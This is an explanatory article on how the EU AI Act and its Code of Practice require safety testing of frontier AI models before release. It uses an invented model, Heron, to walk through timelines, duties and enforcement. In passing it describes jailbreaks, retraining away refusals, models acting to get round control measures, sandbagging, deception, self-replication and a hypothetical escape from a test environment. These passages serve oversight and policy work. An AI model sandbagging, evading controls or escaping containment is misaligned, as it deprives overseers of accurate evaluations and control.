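# Mandatory safety testing of frontier AI models before release: the EU approach and the arguments over it

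## What testing before release is, and what can make it mandatory

Testing before release means examining an AI model for dangerous abilities and behaviour before the public can use it. The policy debate concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. They power products such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which write text and software, answer questions on almost any subject and can work through long tasks on a computer by themselves. The few companies that build them began testing for dangers before any law required it. The European Union has since made testing a legal duty through its AI Act, whose rules for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025.

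The reason to test before release is that developers don't program a frontier model's abilities line by line. They train it on an enormous quantity of text and other data and then have to find out what it can do. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, points out that people often learn of a model's capabilities only after training it, or even after deploying it. Once the model is deployed, a dangerous ability may be available to anyone with an account.

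*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), the EU's voluntary guide to complying with the Act, lists four dangers that every company signing it must assess. A model might help someone carry out a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack, make large-scale cyberattacks easier, or be used to manipulate whole populations or people who make high-stakes decisions. The fourth danger is loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model. Everyday faults such as wrong answers matter too, but the argument over mandatory testing is mostly about these larger-scale harms, which EU law calls systemic risk.

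### What the tests look for

A model evaluation is a structured test of a model. *Safety by Measurement* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a review of the field, distinguishes a model's capabilities (what it can do when testers push it to its limit) from its propensities (what it tends to do by default). Evaluators also test how well a model's safeguards hold.

With cyberattacks, for example, a capability test shows whether the model can find a flaw in software and write code that exploits it. A propensity test shows whether the model, given an ordinary job, breaks into a machine that nobody told it to touch. A safeguard test shows whether the refusals and filters hold when someone asks for an attack, then asks again in other words, in another language, or while posing as a security teacher. Grey and Segerie describe a harder variant, the control evaluation, in which testers check whether the safety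 measures still work when the model itself acts to get round them.

These tests need different versions of the same model. If the version on sale gives no useful answer about culturing a pathogen, it may lack the knowledge or it may have refused. The difference matters because someone may one day get past the refusal. Capability testers therefore want the version with the fewest safeguards, often called the "helpful-only" version. They also try to draw out the model's full abilities with better prompts, more computing time, extra tools or further training, a process called elicitation. The Code requires testers to do this at least as well as the people likely to misuse the model could. The company then has to compare the risk from the fully elicited model with the risk once its safeguards are in place.

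### How evaluators run them

The cheapest method is to ask the model a set of questions with known answers. MMLU, a long-standing general example, has multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. Another set, GPQA, has questions chosen so that a simple web search will not answer them. Evaluators can put the same questions to every new model and compare the scores. A high score shows knowledge, but knowing the steps of a laboratory procedure does not guarantee the ability to carry them out.

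Agent tasks come closer to testing what a model can do. The tester gives the model a goal, such as breaking into a practice network, along with a computer and software (called scaffolding) that lets it use tools and proceed step by step. Results depend heavily on what the tester supplies, so Grey and Segerie recommend varying the tools and resources from the bare minimum to everything that could be relevant.

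In adversarial testing, or red-teaming, people or programs deliberately try to make the model misbehave. They may look for a jailbreak, which is wording that gets past the model's refusals, or retrain the model on a small amount of data to remove them. Much of this work is unscripted, so it can find behaviour that nobody had thought to include in a question set.

Human uplift studies measure how much a model helps a person. In the simplest design, one group attempts a task with the model, a comparable group attempts it with only the internet, and the researchers compare the results. The result is close to what a government wants to know about biological weapons. But these studies are slow and need many volunteers, and the task has to be a harmless stand-in for the real one.

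Samwald and colleagues list all of these as acceptable methods, along with some that are more specialised. For instance, evaluators can build a "model organism", a model deliberately given a flaw so that researchers can study it. They can also write substitute tests for subjects where the real material is classified.

### From the end of training to release

An invented model, Heron, shows who can test at each point.

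While Heron is still in training, its developer saves copies at intervals and can test each one. Only the developer's own staff can test these copies, unless it chooses to share them. If the developer has signed the Code, it sets trigger points in advance, such as a certain amount of computing power or a stage of development, and runs lighter, often automated evaluations when Heron reaches them.

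After the main training run ends, the company trains Heron further to follow instructions and refuse dangerous ones. It can also keep a helpful-only version, which is not trained to refuse. This is a good moment for capability tests, but outsiders can again take part only if the company invites them.

Next, before the public has access, engineers inside the company start using Heron to write software, run experiments and perhaps help build the next model. Discussions of "release" can easily overlook this stage, but the model is already running on company systems, and a thief could steal it. The Code covers this internal use, and a signatory may proceed with it only if it judges the risks acceptable. But the signatory need only complete the full assessment before the model goes on the market, so Heron could be used internally for months after only the lighter tests.

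As release approaches, the company settles on a near-final version of the model and runs its full set of evaluations. Independent evaluators from outside the company usually do their testing at this stage too. Some work for private research organisations, such as METR and Apollo Research, and others work for governments. Two government institutes matter most here.

Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is a research organisation within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. It has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, and it tests leading models both before and after release. It is not a regulator, and companies give it access to unreleased models voluntarily. The chairs who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter noted that UK AISI has no regulation to enforce, in a statement accompanying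 the Future of Life Institute's online edition of the text, *Safety & Security Chapter*.

Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Department of Commerce. CAISI also tests models by agreement with developers. MeriTalk, a government technology news outlet, reports that CAISI's agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic date from August 2024 and that CAISI has since renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements in May 2026, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. By then, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, and developers frequently supplied versions with safeguards reduced or removed.

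How much these outside testers can learn about Heron depends on what access the company gives them and for how long. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes "black-box" access, where testers can only question the model and read its answers, from "white-box" access, where they can also inspect its internal workings and retrain it. Testers usually get black-box access. Under the Code, 20 business days is adequate for most evaluations, but the outside testers of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. A longer window delays release, and the company may keep changing the model in the meantime, so that the version they tested differs from the one it releases.

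Under the Code, Heron's developer then decides whether to release the model. Before releasing it, the developer must send a Model Report with its test results and its reasons for going ahead to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. The legal term for release is "placing on the market", which means making the model available in the EU for the first time.

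From that day anyone with an ordinary account can test Heron, but only through the commercial product, whose filters and usage limits can hide what the model is able to do, as Charnock and colleagues observe. Anything these testers find will come after the public already has the model. The company also continues testing, since signatories must keep monitoring a model after release and, in most cases, give some external evaluators free access to it.

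### What "mandatory" can mean

People who argue about mandatory testing are often arguing about different things, because the term covers three questions: who must test, who sees the results, and who decides whether the model is released.

A state can strictly control what is released without doing the testing itself. A drug manufacturer, for example, runs or pays for its own clinical trials, but a public authority reviews the results and decides whether the drug may go on sale. British practice with AI is nearly the reverse. UK AISI tests the models itself, but the UK government describes AISI's work as helping companies make their own decisions about deployment.

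In the EU, the company must test its model, and if it has signed the Code, it must usually bring in outside evaluators too. Under the Code, it gives the AI Office a Model Report containing all results relevant to understanding the systemic risks, an account of how the evaluators obtained them, and at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. But the company does not need the AI Office's approval to release the model.

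With those questions apart, it is possible to set out five levels of obligation, from the loosest to the strictest.

1. Voluntary testing. The company tests what it likes, shows the results to whom it likes and releases the model when it likes. It may sign an agreement with a government institute, but no law makes it do so.
2. A duty to publish a testing policy. The company must tell the public which dangers it tests for and how it will respond to the results. The law prescribes no particular test, though outsiders can now compare what the company does with what it promised.
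3. A duty to test. The law demands the evaluations themselves, and a regulator can usually ask to see them. The company may still do all the work in-house.
4. A duty to use outside testers. The company's own results are no longer enough, and the law has to settle who counts as independent and how much access they get.
5. Official approval before release. The model stays off the market until an authority agrees.

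Only a requirement for official approval takes the release decision away from the company in advance. If the law only requires the company to test its model or use outside testers, the company does not have to wait for approval, though a regulator may be able to step in later.

The EU's AI Act requires testing. Companies that sign the Code must also use outside testers, unless the model is similar to one already judged safe or they search for a qualified tester and can't find one. The US federal testing described here, under CAISI's agreements with developers, is voluntary. Medicines, by contrast, need official approval.

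The duty to evaluate models comes from the EU's AI Act, while the Code of Practice is a voluntary tool, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). A company may ignore the Code and show by other suitable means that it complies with the Act, as the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains, but it may not skip the evaluations. Enforcement started on 2 August 2026, a year after the rules took effect, and can include demands for information, for access to a model or for its recall.

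In September 2024, Belfield proposed that governments could move through the upper levels in stages. Companies would first have to share the results of their own safety tests, then independent bodies such as the government institutes would run tests too, and in time regulators would authorise release. A dissatisfied regulator could ask for more tests, stronger safeguards or further training. Eventually, regulators would also have to approve the training run, so they would have a say before Heron existed. Authorities already approve rocket launches and certain high-risk biological experiments in advance in much the same way. The agreements that CAISI announced in May 2026 brought in more companies but still did not make testing compulsory for any of them.

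People disagree about how much a government should require. Supporters of the EU's approach want a legal duty to test and a regulator who can see the results, but would let the company decide whether to release the model. Opponents want no legal duty and would leave testing to companies and their voluntary agreements. Others think the EU requires too little, and would make outside testing compulsory for every frontier model or keep each one off the market until an authority has approved it.

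## What the EU AI Act requires before a model is released

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a general-purpose AI model with systemic risk to evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks it poses, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The provider is the company or body that develops a model, or has someone develop it, and places it on the EU market under its own name. Providers based outside the EU, such as a Californian company with customers in France, have the same duties as those based inside it.

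The hard questions are which models legally have "systemic risk" and whether the provider must test before release or may wait until afterwards.

### Which models count

Article 3 of the Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that can competently do a wide range of tasks and that other companies can build into their products. That wording leaves many borderline cases, so the European Commission issued *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* in July 2025 with a rule of thumb. According to the Commission's *General FAQ* on the guidelines, a model normally counts if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. A model that does only one narrow job can fall outside the definition even if it exceeds that threshold, and a very versatile model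 can fall inside it with less computing.

Article 55 covers only the most capable of these models. The Act defines systemic risk as risk that comes from "high-impact capabilities", meaning those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. Nobody can measure that precisely, so the legislators set a numerical threshold, which appears in *Article 51*, the law firm Mishcon de Reya's online copy of the provision. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a hundred times the figure for general-purpose models.

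If the developer of Heron, the invented model from the previous section, trains it on 20,000 chips that each complete 500 trillion useful operations a second, the chips together perform 10^19 operations a second. Heron then reaches the threshold after a million seconds, or just under twelve days.

The definition behind the fixed compute threshold depends on the capabilities of the best models of the day. As those models improve, a model can use more than 10^25 operations in training and still be well short of the frontier. Recital 111 of the Act, reproduced in *CHAPTER V* by the law firm Hannes Snellman, treats training compute as one of several indicators of capability. The Commission must adjust the threshold when technical developments make it necessary.

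The Commission can also designate a model that used less computing, either on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts. The criteria, listed in an annex to the EU AI Act, include the model's benchmark results, its autonomy, the tools it can use and its number of users. The Act presumes that a model has a high impact on the EU market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. A model can hardly acquire that many business users before its release, so if the Commission designates one because of its reach, the evaluations will come after the public has it.

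A provider whose model meets the compute threshold must notify the Commission without delay, and within two weeks at the latest. The two weeks start when the model meets the threshold or when it becomes known that it will. Heron's developer had to reserve the chips and plan the training run in advance, so on a plain reading the two weeks could start before training begins.

The provider may use the notification to argue that its model doesn't belong in the category, for instance because an inefficient training run produced a mediocre model. If the Commission agrees, the extra duties end when it tells the provider so. If it disagrees, the duties apply from the moment the model met the threshold, so objecting doesn't delay them. A provider that stops testing while it waits for an answer and then loses will have been in breach during the wait.

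Companies that adapt someone else's model mostly fall outside these rules. In the Commission's view, a company that retrains an existing model becomes a provider only if the retraining uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original.

The Act waives some paperwork for developers of open-weight models, but the European Commission confirms that none of these exemptions apply to models powerful enough to have systemic risk. A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone who has them can run the model on their own machines. To qualify for the exemptions, a developer must publish the weights, along with information about the model's architecture and use, under a licence that lets everyone use, change and share the model without payment. The developer then need not keep technical documentation for the authorities, write documentation for companies that build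 on the model or, if it is based outside the EU, appoint a representative there.

There is good reason to treat open-weight models at least as strictly as others, because users who have downloaded the weights can retrain the model to remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot take the copies back. According to a commentary published by Mondaq, the Act includes how a model is released and whether its safeguards can be removed among the factors that affect systemic risk. A company that discovers a danger after releasing an ordinary commercial model can still add a filter or close accounts, but the last chance to act on test results for an open-weight model is before release.

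### The four duties in Article 55

The testing duty itself is in Article 55(1)(a). The provider must evaluate its model using standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art, and must carry out and document adversarial testing to find and reduce systemic risks. Adversarial testing is the only method the article names. It contains no list of dangers, no minimum number of tests and no pass mark. Because the protocols and tools must reflect the state of the art, a method that was good enough in 2025 may no longer satisfy the law once evaluators have better ones. The Commission can later ask for the testing records.

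Under Article 55(1)(b), the provider must also assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at EU level from the model's development, release or use. If tests showed that Heron could break into well-defended computer networks, a developer that wrote up the result and released the model unchanged would have done its evaluation, but would struggle to show that it had mitigated the risk. The article doesn't specify how much risk may remain.

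Developers can mitigate risk by limiting who gets the model. A commentary on Mondaq gives the example of Claude Mythos, which Anthropic described as its most capable model for coding. Anthropic offered it only to selected, vetted partners because of what it could do in cyberattacks. According to the commentary, this is exactly the kind of staged access that EU guidance on reducing systemic risk recommends. The example doesn't show that the Act caused Anthropic's decision, which the company explained by citing misuse and the need to give defenders time to adapt.

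The third item, Article 55(1)(c), requires the provider to keep track of serious incidents and report them, with possible corrective measures, to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities "without undue delay". This duty may apply before release, because recital 115, which Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55* prints with the article, refers to incidents caused by a model's development as well as by its use. If Heron got out of a badly sealed test environment and damaged another company's servers, its developer would have a strong reason to report the incident even though Heron was not yet on sale.

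Finally, Article 55(1)(d) requires adequate cybersecurity for the model and the physical infrastructure it runs on. The recital mentions accidental leaks, unauthorised releases and theft, and suggests securing the weights, algorithms, servers and data. Without this protection, the other precautions could fail. A thief who copied the helpful-only version of Heron would have its full abilities without the refusals, and the developer's decision about when and how to release it would have little effect.

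### Whether the tests must come first

Article 55 does not explicitly say that a provider must evaluate its model before release. By contrast, the Act does require a provider from outside the EU to appoint a representative before it places a model on the market. A company could therefore argue that it need not start its evaluation until release day. Recital 97 would support this argument because, as Pistillo (2026) points out in the legal commentary *Internal deployment in the AI Act*, it states that the obligations for general-purpose models should apply once the models are on the market.

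The rest of the evidence goes against that company. Recital 114 says the Act should require providers to evaluate a model "in particular prior to its first placing on the market". Recitals are the explanations that precede the articles of an EU law. They can't create a duty by themselves, but courts use them to interpret unclear articles, and this one is very direct for a recital. Article 55 also covers risks from a model's development, which would be odd if the provider had no duties until development ended.

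The Commission says that a provider whose objection fails has the duties from when its model met the compute threshold, which may be months before release. Pistillo likewise reads Article 55 as requiring measures during development for models that the Act covers.

None of these readings is final, because only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act with authority. The Commission will base its enforcement on its guidelines, but they are not legally binding. They may also change as the technology does, according to the law firm Orrick's comparison of the draft and final versions, *EU Commission* (2025). Still, a company that released Heron without any evaluation would be taking a serious legal risk. The text does not make clear how much a provider must do during training, or how long before release it must finish.

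The same recitals allow for the limits of testing before release. According to recital 111, people may understand a model's full capabilities better after it reaches the market. Under recital 114, providers should keep assessing risks throughout the model's life and monitor it after release.

### What the company may decide for itself

Heron's developer does not need a certificate or anyone's approval to release it. The two-week notification is not a request for approval, and the Act attaches no waiting period to it.

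As written, the Act also does not require an outside tester. Recital 114 mentions "internal or independent external testing", whichever is appropriate. A company can therefore comply by doing all its evaluations with its own staff, provided the work is good enough. Article 55 gives the public no right to see the results, and the authorities must keep any trade secrets they obtain confidential.

Article 55(2) gives a provider a third way to show that it complies, besides the Code and "alternative adequate means": meeting a harmonised European standard, once one exists. A standard would help the provider more in a dispute because meeting it creates a "presumption of conformity". The authorities must then start by assuming that the provider complies, to the extent that the standard covers the duty. The recitals of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law amending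 the Act, state explicitly that a code gives no such presumption.

The Act is stricter about when some less powerful products must be checked. It classes certain AI systems as high-risk because of what they are used for. The European Commission's overview of the law, *AI Act*, gives examples such as software that sorts job applications, scores exams or decides who can have a loan, and AI for robot-assisted surgery. Before selling such a system, the provider must put it through a conformity assessment, a formal check against the Act's requirements. Often the provider may do this itself. In other cases, including some biometric identification systems, a "notified body", an outside organisation designated by a national authority, must do it.

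The Omnibus has since made the AI Office responsible for these third-party assessments, including tests before sale, when a company builds the high-risk system on its own general-purpose model. The Office must delegate the work to notified bodies. If Heron's developer used the model in a biometric product that needed a third-party assessment, the product would have to pass before going on sale, but Heron itself would not, even though it might be far more dangerous.

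One rationale for this is that an assessor can check a recruitment tool against the needs of recruitment, whereas nobody knows all the ways people will use a general-purpose model. Mondaq likens a high-risk system to a supersonic aircraft and a systemic-risk model to a powerful jet engine that could end up in many civilian or military machines. The analogy is imperfect because aviation authorities certify engines as well as aircraft.

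### Models that stay inside the company

Another dispute is whether the Act applies to a model that a company uses internally but hasn't released. Pistillo calls this an open question, and it matters in practice. OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it, and he cites a METR report of May 2026 that found that the best internal models were about two months ahead of the best public ones on average. California's law on frontier models, Senate Bill 53, expressly requires large developers to assess catastrophic risks from internal use, while the EU Act has no equally clear provision.

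The argument that the Act does not cover internal models starts with Article 2(8), which excludes research, testing and development activity on AI models and systems before their release or first use. The definition of a general-purpose model in Article 3(63) makes a similar exception for models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, a guide from an association of privacy professionals, concludes from these two provisions that such models are outside the law.

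The wording of Article 2(1) supports that conclusion. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the amended Act, shows that the law applies to providers that place AI systems on the market or put them into service. For general-purpose models, the article mentions only placing on the market. "Putting into service" includes supplying a system for one's own use, which suggests that the legislators meant in-house use to count for systems but not for models.

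Pistillo's best argument on the other side depends on the difference between a model and a system. A model can do very little by itself. To write software or run experiments, Heron needs an interface, tools and permission to use the company's computers, and together these make it an AI system. Under Recital 97, a company's model counts as placed on the market when the company builds it into its own system and puts that system into service. If the first in-house use counts as putting the system into service, the duties for models start on the day the company's engineers begin working with Heron. Pistillo also considers a broader reading, in which "placing on the market" covers any use in the company's own business, but he finds it less persuasive because it would leave almost no difference between that term and "putting into service".

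Recital 97 also exempts a company's own model from the duties for models if the company uses it purely for internal processes that are not essential for providing a product or service to third parties, and if nobody's rights are affected. The Commission has adopted the reverse as its test, so internal use counts if it is essential for providing a product or service to third parties or if it affects anyone's rights. Freshfields, another law firm, lists internal processes among the guidelines' examples of placing on the market.

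That test clearly covers some uses of Heron. If the developer's Dublin office uses it to reject job applicants, the duties apply because this affects people's rights in the EU. They also apply if the company's paid service can't run without Heron checking for fraud in the background. The answer is less clear if engineers use Heron to write the training software for the next model, because that work could equally be considered essential to a future product or research and development.

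Pistillo tries to reconcile the provisions by reading Article 2(8) as protecting only the work a company does before it starts using a model internally. After that, on his reading, the Act can apply unless the company developed the model and put it into service solely for scientific research and development, which Article 2(6) exempts. Heron's developer would have trouble claiming that exemption if it had meant to sell the model from the start. Pistillo's interpretation is sensible because it gives each provision an effect, but courts do not have to accept it. The Act also requires a connection with the EU, such as staff there who use the system or its output. It is not clear how much connection is enough, and a company might try to avoid the question by keeping Heron in its American offices.

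However the question of internal use is settled, Article 2(8) gives a company little justification for releasing an untested model. It lets the company experiment before release, but once the company places the model on the market, it becomes the model's provider and takes on the duties in Article 55.

### What the Commission can do

The Commission's powers over general-purpose models begin with requests for information. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 91* explains that the Commission may request the documentation a provider drew up under Articles 53 and 55, and any other information it needs to judge whether the provider complies. Article 53 sets the general documentation duties for all such models. The AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider before sending the request, and the scientific panel can also ask the Commission to seek information. The Commission can use this power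 to see Heron's adversarial testing records even if the developer hasn't signed the Code.

If documents are not enough, the Commission can have the model tested. The European Commission's *Article 92* describes a power to evaluate a model, either to assess compliance or to investigate systemic risks. The Commission may appoint independent experts to do the work and may request access through an API (the connection other software uses to reach the model) or other technical means, including access to source code. EU law therefore provides for outside testing of Heron only when the Commission decides to use this power.

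Under Article 93, the Commission may request that a provider reduce a systemic risk if the Commission's own evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern about it. It may also request that the provider restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. Withdrawing an open-weight model could stop the provider from offering new downloads, but it would not affect the copies people already have.

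The current text, given in the European Commission's *Article 93*, allows the Commission to request measures to comply with Article 53 (the general duties) and Article 54 (the rules on EU representatives), but not Article 55. If Heron's developer did a sloppy evaluation, the Commission would apparently have no direct power under this clause to request a better one. It would have to evaluate Heron itself and find a serious concern, justify a restriction on the model, or turn to fines. It is unclear from the text whether the legislators meant to leave Article 55 out.

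For a large company, the maximum fine under Article 101 is 3% of its worldwide annual turnover. If Heron's developer had a turnover of €20 billion, that would be €600 million:

€20,000,000,000 × 0.03 = €600,000,000

This is a large sum, but it equals about eleven days of the company's turnover. A company in a close race might accept the fine in order to release early, if it expected no other consequence. Losing access to the EU market for a few months could easily cost more, so a large developer may worry more about the power to restrict or withdraw a model than about the fine.

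### The timetable and the 2026 amendments

Providers have longer to comply for older models than for new ones.

| Date | What it means for models with systemic risk |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | The duties begin to apply to providers that release new models |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission can enforce the duties, including through fines |
| 2 August 2027 | Providers must comply for models they released before 2 August 2025 |

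The European Commission promised some leniency for the first year to companies that signed the Code. If they had not yet carried out every commitment, the AI Office would assume good faith and help them comply fully. That year is over, but providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, so people in the EU can still lawfully use an older model that has never had an Article 55 evaluation.

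The Omnibus, reported in 2026 as having "delayed the AI Act", did not move these dates. It appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026 and entered into force three days later. It postponed the main rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. It did not change the classification of general-purpose models, the four duties in Article 55, the powers in Articles 91 to 93, the fines in Article 101 or the transition for older models. A provider must therefore already evaluate a frontier model, while the conformity assessment for a high-risk recruitment tool is still more than a year away.

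Some changes in the Omnibus affect how the testing duty is overseen. The Commission can no longer formally approve a code of practice through an implementing act, a kind of secondary legislation. Instead, it must assess whether the code covers the duties in Articles 53 and 55 and publish its conclusion. The amended Act also requires that the AI Office have adequate resources for enforcement, but does not specify an amount.

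The largest change is that the AI Office now has sole responsibility, with some exceptions, for supervising products that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, such as chatbots. To supervise them, its officials may enter a company's premises in the EU, copy its records and seal its offices during an inspection. The Office can also impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover on a company that refuses to cooperate. Articles 91 to 93, which govern the underlying model, do not include a power to enter premises.

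## How the EU Code of Practice turns the duty into a testing procedure

Article 55 does not specify which dangers to test for or how long to spend on them. The EU left such details to its Code of Practice. The reason, according to *The GPAI Code of Practice* by the think tank interface, is that very specific rules for a fast-moving technology can go out of date before they take effect, while vague ones leave companies unsure how to comply.

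The Code has three chapters. The transparency and copyright chapters apply to all providers of general-purpose models. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, sets out the testing procedure and covers only models with systemic risk. It contains ten commitments, divided into more detailed measures, and four appendices.

Suppose that Heron's developer has signed the Code and wants to release Heron on 1 March 2027. It learned on 1 September 2026 that the training run would pass the compute threshold. Leaving public holidays aside, its calendar looks like this:

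| Date | What Heron's developer does |
|---|---|
| 15 September 2026 | Last day to notify the Commission about Heron |
| 13 October 2026 | Last day to confirm its safety framework, if it notified the Commission on 15 September |
| 4 January 2027 | Opens a public call for outside evaluators, which leaves 20 business days for the call and 20 for their tests |
| 1 March 2027 | Releases Heron and gives the AI Office its Model Report or a shorter interim report |
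| 22 March 2027 | Last day to hand over the full Model Report, if the AI Office lets it use the interim route |

### The company's safety framework

The developer begins with a Safety and Security Framework, a document that explains how it judges and reduces risk across all its models. In it, the developer must state which events will trigger extra tests during development, how it will decide whether a risk is acceptable, and which safeguards it will need as its models become more dangerous. It must also estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest danger level its models have reached so far. If governments or other outsiders influence its decision to go ahead with a model, it must explain how.

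A company must confirm its Framework, meaning complete its internal approvals, within four weeks of notifying the Commission and at least two weeks before release. For Heron, the first deadline falls several months before the second. The second comes first only when a company releases a model within six weeks of notifying the Commission. The company must then give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days. At least once a year after release, it must check whether the Framework is still good enough and whether its staff have followed it.

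The Framework also sets out who is responsible for risk. Samwald and colleagues describe one arrangement that satisfies this commitment. The head of research or product manages the models' risks, and an executive with no responsibility for research or products, such as a chief risk officer, monitors that work. A board committee oversees the process, and auditors check that it is adequate. The executive who most wants to release Heron is therefore not the only one who judges its test results. Because the division of responsibilities was unclear, the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) analyses it in detail and adds a checklist for companies.

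While Heron is in training, its developer runs lighter tests at trigger points it has chosen. Giving the model to a wider group of users or connecting it to a new tool can also be a trigger. The lighter tests don't have to meet the standards in Appendix 3, which apply to the full assessment. But if a copy of Heron suddenly solves hacking exercises that the company's previous model failed, the company has to test more broadly or more deeply, or start the full assessment early, without waiting for the next trigger.

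### The full assessment

Before release, the company must complete the full assessment, in which it identifies the systemic risks, analyses each one and decides whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it adds safeguards and repeats the steps.

The company has to include the four specified risks, whatever it thinks of Heron. For weapons and cyberattacks, it must consider whether the model would significantly lower the barriers for attackers or significantly increase the harm they could do. A model that recites textbook chemistry probably does neither, but one that guides a student through work that used to need a specialist may well do at least one.

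For manipulation, Samwald and colleagues single out long conversations and influence that people can't reasonably detect. For loss of control, they list possible causes such as deception, self-replication, resistance to changes in the model's goals, and a model creating or improving other AI models by itself.

The company then looks for other systemic risks under five headings: public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The Code's examples include risks to privacy and public mental health, and concentration of power. A risk counts as systemic only if it is specific to the abilities of the most advanced models, so a company need not treat every fault in a chatbot as systemic.

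For each risk, the company writes scenarios in which the harm occurs. One for Heron might involve a criminal gang with modest skills breaking into a hospital's network. The company gathers evidence that does not depend on the model, such as incident records and expert interviews, and uses it to design the evaluations. Evaluators must also do some open-ended testing to look for behaviour that nobody predicted. The company then models how each scenario could unfold and estimates the probability and severity of the harm. It can give these estimates as numbers, such as a percentage and a sum in euros, or in words such as "moderate", so officials may find it hard to compare estimates from different companies.

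### How the company judges whether a risk is acceptable

For each of the four specified risks, the company must define measurable tiers, or levels of danger, based on what a model can do. At least one tier must be higher than any the model has reached. The company then adds a safety margin in case its evidence is wrong or soon goes out of date.

Suppose Heron's developer defines its top cyber tier as breaking into at least 50% of a set of well-defended practice networks without human help. Heron breaks into 35%, but the testers may have missed better ways of prompting it, and customers may soon connect it to better tools. If the company adds a margin of 20 percentage points to allow for this, it has to treat Heron as if it had scored 55%, which puts it in the top tier. With a margin of 10 points, Heron would stay below that tier. The chapter requires a margin that is appropriate for the risk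 and allows for tests that don't draw out the model's full abilities, later improvements and safeguards that fail, but it doesn't set a figure.

The company may still release Heron if the model reaches a tier, provided it concludes that its safeguards make the risk acceptable. The Framework describes the safeguards needed at each tier. The company might remove dangerous material from the training data, filter requests and answers, or offer the model only to vetted customers at first. The safeguards must withstand people who try to defeat them. They must also suit the way the company distributes the model, because a filter on the company's own servers can't protect an open-weight model that runs on someone else's.

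The company must also protect the model from theft. Its defences must at least guard against insiders and a group of about ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million to spend. That minimum does not include hackers working for a state, but the company must plan for any attackers it expects beyond that minimum.

Under Measure 4.2, the company may proceed with developing, releasing or using a model only if it has determined that the systemic risks are acceptable. This is the strictest rule in the chapter, but the company applies criteria that it wrote itself. CSET (2025), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, considers it critical that companies set these criteria in advance, so that they can't adjust their tolerance for risk when a release is near. It notes that acceptable levels of risk had almost never been defined before.

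That is an improvement, though CSET overstates how firmly the Code binds a company. The company may update its Framework at any time, and no rule forbids it to relax a tier after seeing Heron's results. It would have to record and explain the change, and give the AI Office the new version within five business days. It would also have to justify why the new tier keeps the risk acceptable.

Some frameworks also contain "marginal-risk" clauses that let a company go further with a model because a competitor has already released something potentially unsafe. The AI Office discussed these clauses with signatories in July 2026. According to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026), an account by a civil society project, officials said companies should use them only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards. Without that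 restriction, any company could use the least careful company's releases to justify going further.

Criticism of self-written criteria has continued since enforcement began. Martino Lena (2026) argues in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims* that companies judge what "safe" means and when to stop testing without having to disclose these judgements as decisions. She proposes a public taxonomy to make such choices visible without dictating them. Her complaint is only partly right about signatories, because they must justify to the AI Office why they consider a risk acceptable and record key decisions in case it asks, though the public sees much less of this.

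### What Appendix 3 requires of the tests

Appendix 3 begins with three standards of scientific quality. Internal validity means a result is accurate for the test itself. If Heron had already seen the questions in training, or tried each task only once, the company could learn little from the score. External validity means the result is a fair guide to behaviour outside the test. A practice network with no security staff may be easier to break into than a real one, so the company should document the difference. Reproducibility means other researchers can get consistent results with the same data, code and conditions.

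Elicitation must be at least state of the art. The company must match the skill of likely misusers and test Heron as customers will use it. If it plans to sell Heron with a coding tool, it must give the testers an equivalent tool. It must also minimise the risk of sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs worse in a test than it could.

The more the company relies on a safeguard, the more thoroughly it must test that safeguard. If it considers Heron's biological risk acceptable only because a filter blocks certain questions, its testers need to try hard to get past the filter. If Heron can provide almost no information about pathogens even without the filter, they can spend less effort testing it.

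A testing team should combine technical skill with knowledge of the danger in question. Samwald and colleagues suggest that a relevant PhD, a widely used evaluation that the tester designed, or three years' work in the field might show this expertise, though none of these is a formal requirement. The team also needs enough computing power to repeat tests, and engineers to fix software bugs that would make the model look weaker than it is.

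The 20-business-day figure is also an example. A company that gave its testers ten days would not automatically break a rule, but it would have to explain why ten were enough.

### Outside evaluators and the two exemptions

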